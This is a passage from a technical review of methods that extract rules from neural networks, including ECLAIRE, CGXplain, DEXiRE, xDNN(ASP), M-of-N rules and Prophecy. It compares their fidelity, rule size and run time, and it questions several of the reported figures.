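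However, confidence does not reflect how many examples a rule covers. A rule that covers two examples and is right about both has a confidence of 1, so it ranks above a rule that covers 10,000 examples and is right about 95 percent of them, even though dropping the second rule would do far more damage. Ranking rules by coverage as well as confidence might allow heavier pruning.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested each option separately, so it is unclear how much the options would save in combination. Using half the examples and a third of the layers might reduce fidelity more than the separate losses suggest, because fewer layers leave fewer rules to offset a mistaken one.

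### Choosing the minimum split size

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe ECLAIRE's sensitivity to μ as one of its biggest limitations. The best value varies by task, and finding it on a large dataset can take a lot of trial and error. They report that values between 0.00001 and 0.0001 times the number of training examples usually work well, and that values between 0.0002 and 0.0005 times that number can give much shorter rules with a small loss of fidelity.

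Their own main results do not fit this advice very well. With C5.0, the best values of μ for ECLAIRE ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0066 times the number of training examples, all above the recommended range. The searches did not include lower values, and on MiniBooNE anything below 0.0005 took more than six hours. The advice also makes little sense for small datasets. For the XOR task, with 800 training examples, it would set μ to less than one example, which imposes no limit.

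Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also chose μ using the test data, trying a range of values for each method and reporting the rule set that performed best. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, because part of the best score may be luck. On the two breast cancer tasks, they tried 14 values for ECLAIRE but three each for REM-D and DeepRED, which gave ECLAIRE more chances to find a good one.

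A fairer procedure would choose μ on a separate set of examples. This is easier for rule extraction than for ordinary learning, because measuring fidelity requires only the network's predictions, so any realistic unlabelled inputs would do. The main obstacle is time, since each value of μ requires a complete extraction. At 49 minutes each, the 11 values that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried for ECLAIRE on MiniBooNE would take about nine hours per fold. They leave a more systematic way of choosing μ to future work. Another approach is to limit the length of the rules directly, as learners that use column generation do.

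## Other ways to learn and combine the intermediate rules

ECLAIRE can use any rule learner, and on the letter-recognition data this choice mattered more than the use of the hidden layers.

### CART instead of C5.0

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried CART on this task because C5.0 did badly even without a network. When they trained both learners on the true letters, C5.0's rules were only 63.1 percent accurate, while CART's reached 86 percent. Using CART inside the extraction methods had a similar effect:

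| Method | Fidelity with C5.0 | Rules with C5.0 | Fidelity with CART | Rules with CART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogical baseline | 60.3% | 468 | 85.2% | 1,094 |
| ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 1,219 | 85.3% | 3,706 |
| ECLAIRE* | 64.7% | 1,842 | 88.8% | 4,800 |
| REM-D | 4.0% | 13,144 | 11.1% | 8,836 |
| DeepRED | 4.1% | 16,203 | 9.0% | 66 |

ECLAIRE's fidelity was 30 points higher, but it produced three times as many rules, and the average rule grew from 5.4 to 12.3 terms. The whole rule set grew from about 6,600 terms to about 46,000. Extraction took 100 seconds instead of 473 but used nearly five times as much memory.

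With C5.0, ECLAIRE is 4.6 points behind the baseline, so using the hidden layers seems to hurt performance. With CART, the two are level, although ECLAIRE needs more than three times as many rules. An experiment with only one learner therefore can't establish whether a weakness comes from the extraction method or the learner. The lead of ECLAIRE* over the baseline is better supported because it appears with both learners, at 4.4 points with C5.0 and 3.6 with CART.

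The CART results also weaken the suggestion that ECLAIRE did badly on the letters because each premise is true for so few examples. CART learned from similarly unbalanced labels and still matched the baseline. C5.0 also did badly in the baseline, where the labels are the 26 letters.

The searches for the two learners covered different minimum split sizes, however. CART did best with a minimum of less than two examples, which imposes no limit. The search for C5.0 started at five, where the C5.0 baseline did best, so smaller values might have improved it. REM-D and DeepRED stayed close to guessing with either learner because they finished in time only with very small trees.

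### Column generation in CGXplain

C5.0 and CART choose one test at a time and never reconsider it. Hemker and colleagues presented CGXplain (Column Generation eXplainer, or CGX) at an ICLR workshop in 2023. They suspect that tree learners cause most of the excess length and instability of extracted rule sets. CGXplain instead searches for whole rules using column generation, which Sanjeeb Dash, Oktay Günlük and Dennis Wei applied to rule learning in 2018.

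The learner first turns each numeric input into a list of on/off tests, such as x1 > 0.5. Any conjunction of these tests is a candidate rule, so 100 tests already give 166,750 candidates with up to three terms. All the rules predict the same class, and a default rule gives the other class. The learner looks for the set of rules with the lowest cost:

cost = errors + λ0·(number of rules) + λ1·(number of terms)

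An example of the predicted class counts as one error if no rule covers it. An example of the other class counts as one error for every rule that covers it. The user sets the penalties λ0 and λ1, and higher values give fewer and shorter rules. CART's cost-complexity pruning also adds a penalty for each leaf, and therefore for each rule, but it can only cut back a tree that CART has already grown one test at a time.

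Finding the cheapest set exactly would take too long. The learner therefore allows a rule to be partly selected, with a weight between 0 and 1. This makes the task a linear program, a type of problem for which fast solvers exist. There are still too many candidates to list, so the learner generates them as it needs them:

1. Start with a few candidate rules and solve the linear program for these alone.
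2. Read off a price for each example of the predicted class. The price, between 0 and 1, is the amount by which the cost would fall if the example no longer needed covering. (The prices solve a second linear program, the dual of the first.)
3. Search for a new rule whose own cost is lower than the total price of the examples it would correctly cover.
4. Add the best such rule and solve the program again. When no new rule helps, choose the final set from the rules generated so far, this time without partial selections.

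Suppose that a candidate rule with three terms covers 12 examples of the class, each with a weight of 1, and two examples of the other class. With λ0 = 4 and λ1 = 1, the rule's penalty is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is less than the total weight of 12, so the learner adds the rule. With λ0 = 8, the penalty is 13, and the learner leaves the rule out.

The simpler version of the method, CGX-ped, applies this learner to the inputs and the network's predicted classes. It is a pedagogical baseline with a different learner. The full version, CGX-dec, uses the hidden layers to correct it:

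1. Start with the rules from CGX-ped.
2. Label each training example according to whether these rules disagree with the network.
3. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the disagreements from the layer's activations.
4. Replace each of these rules with a conjunction of tests on the inputs. To find it, form many conjunctions and keep the one that disagrees least often with the hidden rule.
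5. Add the new rule to the set only if it increases fidelity.

Like ECLAIRE, CGX-dec goes straight from each hidden layer to the inputs, so the number of rules does not multiply. Step 5 also ensures that the hidden layers cannot lower fidelity on the examples used for the check. The pseudocode does not specify how a rule that predicts a disagreement becomes a rule for a class. If all the rules predict the same class, adding one can correct only examples that the earlier rules missed, not those they wrongly covered.

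### What CGXplain gained

Hemker and colleagues compared the two versions with ECLAIRE on four of its tasks and on FICO, a dataset for predicting whether applicants will repay a home-equity loan:

| Task | ECLAIRE fidelity | CGX-ped fidelity | CGX-dec fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | CGX-ped rules | CGX-dec rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 91.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 87 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
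| MAGIC | 87.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 392 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| MB-ER | 94.7% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 48 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| MB-HIST | 89.4% | 89.1% | 89.6% | 30 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| FICO | 66.5% | 91.1% | 92.4% | 161 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

CGX-dec produces far smaller rule sets than ECLAIRE. Hemker and colleagues report more than 80 percent fewer terms, which holds on every task except MB-HIST, where CGX-dec has 32 terms and ECLAIRE has 75, a reduction of 57 percent. The gains in fidelity are modest except on MAGIC and FICO, and ECLAIRE's fidelity figure for FICO is probably a mistake. Its rules are reported as having 66.5 percent fidelity and 84.9 percent accuracy on FICO, where the network itself is only just over 70 percent accurate. The two numbers were most likely swapped, which would make the fidelity gain 7.5 points instead of 26.

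The methods may also have explained different networks. Hemker and colleagues trained and tuned their own networks, but ECLAIRE's fidelity on the four shared tasks matches the 2021 paper to the decimal, including the standard deviations. New networks would be unlikely to reproduce these numbers, so the numbers may come from the earlier experiments.

Most of the improvement comes from the learner. On MAGIC, the baseline has a fidelity of 85.4 percent with C5.0 and 90.4 percent with column generation, and the hidden layers add 1.1 points. Across the five tasks, the hidden layers add between 0 and 1.3 points. This gain is clearly larger than the variation between folds only on FICO, where fidelity hardly varied.

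The effect of the learner is clearest on XOR. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this task to argue that hidden layers help, since ECLAIRE succeeded where the C5.0 baseline found no rules. CGX-ped ignores the hidden layers and still reaches 92.4 percent, because it evaluates x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 as a whole instead of one test at a time. Bayesian Rule Sets, also a pedagogical learner, reached 91.3 percent. Hidden layers can therefore make up for a greedy learner on XOR, but a better learner doesn't need them there.

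Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers are worth using on harder tasks, where the network is less accurate. XOR and FICO fit this pattern. MB-ER does not fit it well. Its gain of 1.0 points is almost as large as MAGIC's, although the network in the ECLAIRE paper was more accurate on MB-ER (97.9 percent) than on MAGIC (86.3 percent).

### Alignment and stability

High fidelity does not guarantee that the rules use the same inputs as the network. If two inputs are strongly correlated, the network may rely on one and the rules on the other. Hemker and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of alignment. Performance alignment is fidelity. Feature alignment compares two rankings of the inputs, one by their importance in the rules and the other by their importance to the network according to SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributes to individual predictions. The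 score is the rank-biased overlap:

overlap = (1 − p)·(A1 + p·A2 + p²·A3 + …)

Here Ad is the share of inputs that the two rankings have in common in their top d places, and p, between 0 and 1, determines how much the lower places count. If two long rankings differ only in the order of their top two inputs, A1 is 0 and all the other shares are 1, so the overlap is p.

CGX-dec scored higher than ECLAIRE on every dataset, by 10 to 20 percent according to Hemker and colleagues. This is only indirect evidence that the rules use the network's inputs, since SHAP and LIME are themselves approximations. Both methods also treat the network as a black box, so the score does not measure whether the rules match what happens inside it. The comparison omits CGX-ped, so it does not test whether the hidden layers improve alignment.

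In this paper, a method is stable if it produces the same rules every time it runs on the same network and data. CGXplain is stable in this sense, while ECLAIRE's rules change with the random seed. This definition doesn't cover how much CGXplain's rules would change with slightly different training data.

CGXplain's smaller rule sets often take longer to extract. In experiments for *NEUROLOGIC*, CGXplain took 463 seconds on MB-ER, which has 1,000 inputs, while ECLAIRE took 124. On MAGIC, which has ten inputs but many more examples, CGXplain was faster, taking 45 seconds to ECLAIRE's 240. Hemker and colleagues name the number of inputs as one of the main limits on CGXplain's speed.

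### Binary neurons in DEXiRE

CGXplain changes the learner but leaves the activations as they are. Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022), in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, simplify the activations first, so that every hidden neuron is either on (1) or off (−1). Their method, DEXiRE (Deep Explanations and Rule Extraction), does the following:

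1. Copy the network and replace its hidden layers with binary ones that have the same weights.
2. Retrain the copy briefly to recover its accuracy. Ordinary training fails on a function that jumps from −1 to 1, because its slope is zero everywhere else. DEXiRE uses the hard-tanh function to approximate the jump. It leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything beyond.
3. Run the training examples through the copy and record which neurons are on.
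4. For each class and hidden layer, find the most frequent value of each neuron. Ignore neurons that have the same value for every example.
5. Learn a Boolean rule for the class from the remaining neurons. One option is a sum of products, which joins combinations of neuron values with OR. Another is OneR, which uses only the best single test.
6. Remove rules that cover too few examples of their class, and use a satisfiability solver to find contradictions.
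7. Learn rules that predict the first hidden layer's binary activations from the inputs.
8. Substitute backwards from the output until the rules test only inputs. Contreras and colleagues call this inverse substitution.

A binary neuron can appear in only two terms, on and off, whereas DeepRED may need a separate tree for each of many thresholds on the same neuron. Binary activations also make it easy to see which neurons distinguish the classes. In a network that detects forged banknotes, one neuron in the second hidden layer is usually on for one class and off for the other.

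In the copy of a network for breast cancer diagnosis, seven of the ten neurons in the first hidden layer never changed, nor did two of the three in the second. DEXiRE's rules for the remaining neurons are short:

- Second hidden layer: IF h2,1 is on THEN benign, otherwise malignant
- First hidden layer: IF h1,1 is on OR h1,9 is off THEN benign, otherwise malignant

The final rules use two measurements of the cells, both on a standardised scale. They classify a tumour as malignant if the worst value for concave points is above 0.388 or the mean perimeter is above 0.4003, and as benign otherwise.

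In this example, every layer's rules predict the class directly. The first hidden layer's rules and the rules linking that layer to the inputs would therefore be enough to classify any example, so it is unclear what the second layer adds. The paper shows the merging in a diagram and one line of pseudocode but does not list the rules that connect h1,1 and h1,9 to the inputs, so readers cannot check the substitution.

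The rules for hidden neurons describe the binary copy rather than the original network. In the original breast cancer network, the second hidden layer passes on three continuous values, but in the copy only a single yes or no. González's retrained networks have the same problem. The final fidelity score does compare the rules with the original network, but only with its predicted classes.

### DEXiRE's results

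Contreras and colleagues compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE on six small datasets, with between 150 and 1,797 examples:

| Dataset | Classes | ECLAIRE fidelity | DEXiRE fidelity | ECLAIRE terms | DEXiRE terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 93% | 90% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Banknotes | 2 | 95% | 95% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 86% | 90% | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Iris flowers | 3 | 89% | 90% or 95% | 5.6 | 4.0 |
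| Wine | 3 | 84% | 87% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Digits, 60% coverage | 10 | 81% | 43% | 81.0 | 37.6 |
| Digits, 25% coverage | 10 | 81% | 79% | 81.0 | 44.8 |

(For the iris data, the paper's text and table give different values.)

The coverage threshold in step 6 controls the size of the rule set. By default, DEXiRE keeps a rule only if it covers at least 60 percent of the examples in its class. If half the people in a dataset write a 7 with a bar and half without, and each form needs its own rule, DEXiRE drops both rules. This probably explains why fidelity on the digits was low and recovered when Contreras and colleagues lowered the threshold to 25 percent.

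The abstract reports up to 74 percent fewer terms than ECLAIRE, but that figure is the difference divided by the average of the two counts. Relative to ECLAIRE's count, the largest reduction is 54 percent, on the digits with the default threshold, where fidelity is only 43 percent. At the 25 percent threshold, the reduction is 45 percent, with a loss of two points.

DEXiRE was also faster on every dataset, although the times probably don't include retraining the copy. On the iris data, extraction took less than a millisecond, which is too short to retrain even a tiny network.

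These experiments had no pedagogical baseline, so they cannot show whether the hidden layers helped. Contreras and colleagues point out that inputs that separate the classes well tend to appear in the rules whatever the method. For breast cancer, the example rule sets from DEXiRE and ECLAIRE both split the worst value for concave points at 0.388. A tree fitted to the network's answers might well have had the same split.

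### DEXiRE without hidden layers

*DEXiRE for Explaining Head and Neck Cancer Classification* applies the method to a medical problem. Later development of the method has moved away from hidden layers. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026) describe a version that also works with models that have no layers. It learns rules for these models from the inputs and the model's predictions, as the pedagogical baseline does.

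DEXiRE-EVO extracts rules without using hidden layers. It starts with 120 candidate rule lists and improves them over up to 500 generations by exchanging parts between lists and randomly changing thresholds, inputs and rules. It favours lists whose predictions match the model's and whose rules test the inputs the model relies on, as measured by Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), another explanation method.

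Fabbretti and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts which of 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms will go bankrupt. They chose XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, because it predicted better than the neural network they had also trained. The firms that one of the extracted rule lists predicts will go bankrupt include those at least nine years old whose cash flow is no more than 2 percent of their assets.

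Because only 1.4 percent of the yearly records precede a bankruptcy, they measured fidelity separately for each predicted class and averaged the two. DEXiRE-EVO scored 85.6 percent and DEXiRE 83.2 percent. The gap in agreement with CIU was much larger, at 0.68 for DEXiRE-EVO and 0.44 for DEXiRE, but only DEXiRE-EVO optimises this score directly. Searching for whole rule lists avoids both greedy splits and substitution, but the resulting rules do not describe what happens between a network's inputs and its outputs.

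### One layer, or one nested formula

*NEUROLOGIC* keeps the hidden neurons but uses only one layer, which the user chooses. For each class, it looks for neurons that are more active on that class than on others, and gives each neuron the threshold with the highest purity:

purity = share of the class at or above the threshold + share of other classes below it

If 90 percent of the class is at or above the threshold and 80 percent of the other examples are below it, the purity is 1.7 out of 2. A decision tree then combines the best neurons into rules, and a separate learner describes each neuron in terms of the inputs. This learner can use sums and other functions of several inputs, which suit the slanted boundaries of neurons better than thresholds on single inputs do. But it learns only from examples of the neuron's own class, so its description may be wrong for examples of other classes.

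On the tasks it shares with CGXplain, *NEUROLOGIC* took between 1 and 17 seconds. Its fidelity was 0.7 to 2.1 points lower than CGX-dec's on XOR, MAGIC and MB-ER, and 2.4 points higher on MB-HIST. The paper overstates how much shorter *NEUROLOGIC*'s rules are. It compares their average of 2.7 terms per rule on MB-HIST with 27.8 for CGXplain, which is the total number of terms in all of CGX-ped's rules. Those rules average about 5.3 terms each.

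*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) combines all the layers. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1 and a AND b has the value max(0, a + b − 1). If a is 0.6 and b is 0.7, then a AND b is 0.3. A neuron with two weights of 1, a bias of −1 and outputs limited to the range from 0 to 1 computes a AND b, so one can read the neuron's formula directly from its weights.

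The method works through the network layer by layer, starting at the inputs. If a neuron has no direct formula, the method tries every way of splitting it into a tree of two-input neurons and keeps the closest match. Closeness is exp(−e), where e is the mean absolute difference between the outputs, so an average difference of 0.05 gives a score of about 0.95. The result is a single formula over the inputs.

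Substituting one formula into another does not require multiplying out the brackets, so the number of rules cannot explode as it does in DeepRED. But the formula can still become long and deeply nested, and the method needs a network whose training has pushed the weights towards whole numbers such as −1 and 1. *xDNN(ASP)* avoids multiplying out brackets and needs no special training, because it learns C5.0 rules between neighbouring layers and does not merge them.

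## Keeping separate rules for each layer

Merged rules map inputs directly to classes, so they cannot show what the hidden neurons represented. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, notes that ECLAIRE's rules do not reveal the network's topology, and the same is true of DeepRED's final rules. The alternative is to keep the intermediate rules for each layer. To classify an example, a program works out which statements about the first hidden layer are true, uses them to do the same for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the class.

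Leaving the rules unmerged also stops their number from multiplying with depth.

### A logic program with one level per layer

In *xDNN(ASP)*, Ly Ly Trieu and Tran Cao Son write the intermediate rules in answer set programming (ASP), a kind of logic programming in which "not a" holds whenever the program cannot derive a. The method fits much the same chain of trees as DeepRED, running C5.0 for each threshold used in the layer above. It then writes every rule as a clause of the program instead of merging the rules.

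For the class rules, the pseudocode takes the classes from the training data, not from the network's predictions. If the network misclassifies a training example, C5.0 therefore learns from the correct class instead of the network's prediction.

If one rule tests h2,1 ≤ 0.5 and another tests h2,1 > 0.5, the program learns rules for whichever term it processes first and writes the other as its negation. This avoids building a second tree and guarantees that exactly one of the two terms holds for any input. The drawback is that if C5.0 finds no rules for a term that is rarely true, the program treats that term as always false and its opposite as always true.

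Several class rules can apply to the same example. The class with the most applicable rules wins, and the rules' confidence on the training data breaks ties.

### Following one prediction

Trieu and Son illustrate the method with a network that computes the XOR of two on/off inputs. It has four neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second, all with hyperbolic tangent activations. The training set contains each of the four possible inputs twice. Only two hidden neurons appear in the rules:

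| x1 | x2 | h1,2 | h2,1 | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

The program has six rules, two for each level:

- IF h2,1 ≤ −0.372 THEN class 0
- IF NOT (h2,1 ≤ −0.372) THEN class 1
- IF h1,2 ≤ 0.223 THEN h2,1 ≤ −0.372
- IF h1,2 > 0.746 THEN h2,1 ≤ −0.372
- IF x1 ≤ 0 AND x2 ≤ 0 THEN h1,2 ≤ 0.223
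- IF x1 > 0 AND x2 > 0 THEN h1,2 > 0.746

If both inputs are 1, the last rule applies, so the program derives h1,2 > 0.746, then h2,1 ≤ −0.372, and then class 0. If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, neither of the rules about the inputs applies. The program can then derive nothing about h1,2, so it cannot derive h2,1 ≤ −0.372, and the negated rule gives class 1.

Merging would reduce the rules for class 0 to "both inputs off" and "both inputs on". The unmerged program also shows that h1,2 roughly counts the inputs that are on. Its activation is low when neither input is on, higher when one is, and highest when both are.

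However, the rules for h2,1 cannot fully describe how the network computes it. The hyperbolic tangent always rises with its input, so if h2,1 depended on h1,2 alone, it would only rise or only fall as h1,2 increased. In the table, it rises from −0.441 to 0.521 and then falls. At least one of the other three first-layer neurons must therefore affect h2,1, but C5.0 left them all out because h1,2 was enough to separate the four cases. Intermediate rules describe which activations occur together on the training examples, and this can differ from how the weights determine those activations.

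### Accuracy and size of the program

The experiments use the XOR dataset from the ECLAIRE paper and a harder variant, Modified-XOR, in which the class depends on three of the ten inputs instead of two. As a baseline, Trieu and Son trained an ordinary decision tree with the Weka software:

| Dataset | Networks tested | Network accuracy | Program accuracy | Decision tree accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
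| XOR | 5 | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% | 84.4% |
| Modified-XOR | 5 | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% | 52.3% |

The program was far more accurate than the tree on both datasets, but adding a third relevant input widened the gap between the program's accuracy and the network's from at most 2.5 points to between 8 and 10.

Fidelity in this paper means the program's accuracy relative to the network's, not how often the two agree, and it appears only in charts. Given the two accuracies, the most accurate XOR program must agree with the network between 90.3 and 97.7 percent of the time, and the most accurate Modified-XOR program between 75.3 and 91.5 percent.

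These networks had only one hidden layer. The rules between one hidden layer and the next, which are the main reason for keeping a hierarchy, appear only in the example with four distinct inputs.

The paper gives no rule counts. Trieu and Son state that the program's size is linear in the size of the network, which is true for a fixed training set. With N training examples, a neuron has at most N − 1 useful thresholds, so a layer of n neurons needs at most n·(N − 1) trees, each with at most N leaves. For 16 neurons and 800 examples, this bound still allows 12,784 trees. Trieu and Son concede that the program may be hard to inspect by eye and suggest analysing it by computer.

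One such analysis scores each hidden neuron by multiplying the number of times it appears in conclusions by the number of times it appears in premises. In a Modified-XOR network with 128 hidden neurons, a small group accounted for most of the total score. Trieu and Son then tried a network with only ten hidden neurons, which was 92.1 percent accurate, compared with 91.9 percent for the original. This confirms that the task needed fewer than 128 neurons, but it doesn't show that the score identified the important ones. A direct test would delete the low-scoring neurons from the original network and measure how much accuracy falls.

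*Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks’ Latent Space* (Wang and Paschke, 2023) presents an earlier method that also organises its rules as a hierarchy. The method, EDICT (Extracting Deep Interpretable Concepts using Trees), uses decision trees to find concepts that the network has learned. Wang and Paschke developed it because earlier decompositional methods produced rules that were too numerous and complex to read. They report faster extraction and more readable rules than those methods across several datasets, with competitive accuracy and fidelity. Trieu and Son instead accept a program that people may struggle to read in return for one that follows the network's structure.

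### M-of-N rules

A hierarchy is readable only if each layer has short rules. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, by Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez, is the main test of whether such rules exist. They describe each neuron by an M-of-N rule, which holds if at least M of its N terms are true. For example, 2-of-{x1, x2, NOT x3} is short for three ordinary premises: x1 AND x2, x1 AND NOT x3, and x2 AND NOT x3.

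An M-of-N rule suits a neuron better than a single conjunction because many different combinations of inputs can turn a neuron on. The rule is itself a simple neuron, with equal weights and a threshold of M.

To find a rule for a neuron, the method does the following:

1. Choose the threshold on the neuron's activation that gives the most information about the network's output.
2. For each input to the neuron, choose the threshold that gives the most information about whether the neuron is above its own threshold. Negate the term if the connecting weight is negative.
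3. Sort the terms by the size of their weights, largest first.
4. For every N, take the first N terms and try every M from 1 to N. Also try the two trivial rules, "always true" and "always false".
5. Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

Sorting the terms by weight makes the search feasible. A neuron with 25 inputs has about 419 million possible M-of-N rules once the terms are fixed, but only 325 of them use the N terms with the largest weights. The best rule is always among these 325 if the inputs can take every combination of values, but it may not be if some inputs are correlated.

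The loss balances error against complexity:

loss = error + β·complexity

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree. The complexity is the logarithm of the number of terms in the rule when it is written out as ordinary premises, divided by the same logarithm for the longest possible rule. For example, a 5-of-13 rule expands to 1,287 premises of five terms each, or 6,435 terms in total.

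Odense and d'Avila Garcez give three rules for a neuron that looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The paper prints their errors as 0.025, 0.043 and 0.13 percent, but these are probably fractions, because elsewhere it prints 0.013 percent for rules that are about 98.7 percent accurate. On that reading, and with the complexities calculated from the formula, the losses are:

| Rule | Error | Complexity | Loss with β = 0 | Loss with β = 0.1 | Loss with β = 1 |
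| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-of-13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.51 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.18 |
| 1-of-1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Each value of β favours a different rule, so varying β shows how much accuracy each simplification costs.

On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their M-of-N search with CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. At similar complexity, the M-of-N rules were 0.7 to 3.1 points less accurate. In one case CORELS took 1,800 seconds, compared with one second for the M-of-N search. CORELS ran out of memory on a network for DNA sequences.

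### Which layers had short rules

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST digits. Each had two convolutional layers, whose neurons take input from only small patches, then a layer of 128 neurons connected to every neuron in the previous layer, and then the output layer. One network used rectified linear units in its convolutional layers and one used the hyperbolic tangent. The third network's first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The rules for each layer used the network's true activations from the previous layer, so errors could not accumulate.

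In the first two networks, only the output layer had rules that Odense and d'Avila Garcez considered both accurate and simple enough. The layer of 128 neurons was the worst, with a substantial error even for the most complex rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of its inputs are too weak to be included in a rule but together have a significant effect. The convolutional layers were in between. Their rules could be much simpler in the hyperbolic tangent network than in the one with rectified linear units, with little loss of accuracy.

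The autoencoder network had the opposite pattern. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe, but no rules of any complexity were accurate for its output layer. (The abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the networks whose output layers are "highly explainable".)

Rules extracted with a small complexity penalty (β = 0.1) from output layers trained in the ordinary way were still 98.7 percent accurate on MNIST, 98.8 percent on pictures of clothing and 99.9 percent on photographs of faces. These figures are less impressive than they look, because if an output neuron is on for only one of ten digits, a rule that always predicts "off" is already about 90 percent accurate.

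Odense and d'Avila Garcez also altered 1,000 images so that the MNIST network misclassified all of them. The output-layer rules classified 376 of these correctly, which the researchers see as a possible defence against such attacks. But the rules disagreed with the network on more than a third of the images, so they are a poor guide to how it behaves on unusual inputs.

These results support Odense and d'Avila Garcez's doubts about explaining whole networks with rules, but they cover only one form of rule, which uses a single threshold for each neuron, and the search can miss better rules. Decision trees can use several thresholds per neuron, so they might do better on the middle layers, though with longer rules.

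Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, obtained very short rules for deep hidden layers by asking a different question. They did not try to explain a layer's neurons from the layer before. For each hidden layer, they recorded which neurons were on and fitted a CART tree that predicts the digit directly. These are the averages for MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons:

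| Hidden layer | Tests in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 6 | 10 | 97.8% |
| 7 to 10 | 9 | 97.8–97.9% |

From the seventh layer on, each tree has only nine tests, the fewest that a tree with two-way splits needs to tell ten digits apart. Nearly every training image produces its own pattern of active neurons in the first layer, but by the last few layers most images of a digit share one or two patterns.

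The two studies are compatible because a late layer can separate the classes cleanly even if its neurons depend on the previous layer in complicated ways. The short trees explain less than their accuracy suggests, because the network's choice of digit is largely fixed by the seventh layer. Most of the recognition happens in the early layers, where the trees have hundreds or thousands of tests.

### Rules from one layer to the output

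Some researchers use rules about hidden activations without tracing them back to the inputs or connecting them across layers. Prophecy, a tool that grew out of *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), fits a decision tree to one layer's activations and keeps as rules the paths to leaves whose examples all have the same label. The label can be the predicted class or whether the prediction is correct.

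*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) then tries to prove the rules. It uses Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to search for an input that satisfies a rule but gets a different class from the one the rule predicts. The search covers only the range of values found among the training examples that satisfy the rule. If the proof fails or takes too long, the tool narrows the range to the activations of one example, and finally to that single input, where the proof must succeed. A successful proof can therefore cover anything from a large region to a single input.

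Two rules for an MNIST network show how much the choice of layer matters. In the table, precision is the share of examples satisfying the premise that the rule classifies correctly, and recall is the share of the relevant examples that satisfy it:

| Rule for | Layer | Terms | Test precision | Test recall | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 5 | last layer, 10 neurons | 12 | 100% | 78.2% | complete in 15 seconds |
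| Digit 2 | layer before, 32 neurons | 15 | 94.7% | 18.4% | 6 of 9 other digits ruled out in 20 minutes |

The rule for digit 5 was easy to prove because it tests the output neurons. It requires the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below 1,800, which left the solver only the digit 9 to rule out. The rule for digit 2 tests hidden neurons, and the solver ran out of time trying to rule out three of the other digits.

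The rules have several practical uses:

- A monitor can compare new inputs with rules for correct and incorrect predictions, and flag the network's answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.
- A repair tool can use rules for correct behaviour as a target when it adjusts suspicious weights.
- Rules learned from clean and deliberately poisoned examples can help detect poisoned inputs.
- A solver can split a difficult proof about a whole network into two easier ones, from the inputs to a hidden-layer rule and from that rule to the output.

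None of these requires anyone to know what the neurons mean, but the rules must hold on new data. Gopinath and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, by looking for rules that predict when it confuses cars and trucks. They had 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images. Both rules they report were perfectly precise on the training images. On the test images, precision was 67.0 percent for the rule predicting correct answers and 36.4 percent for the rule predicting mistakes. The reported figures imply that the test set contained 100 correct answers and 49 mistakes, so always guessing "correct" would be right 67.1 percent of the time. Gopinath and colleagues say the rules show potential, but with so many activations to choose from, a decision tree can easily separate a few hundred images by chance.

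### Rules for features that people can name

Feature-guided analysis uses the same technique to predict features that people have labelled in the images, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Its developers tested it on TaxiNet, which helps an aircraft follow a runway's centre line, and on a YOLOv4 object detector for driving. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, could not get the original networks and data, so they rewrote the program and applied it to MNIST and to microscope images of lymphomas. For each feature, they kept the rule that covered the most training examples. The averages over all features are:

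| Task | Test precision | Test recall | Terms per rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TaxiNet (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4 (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphomas (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

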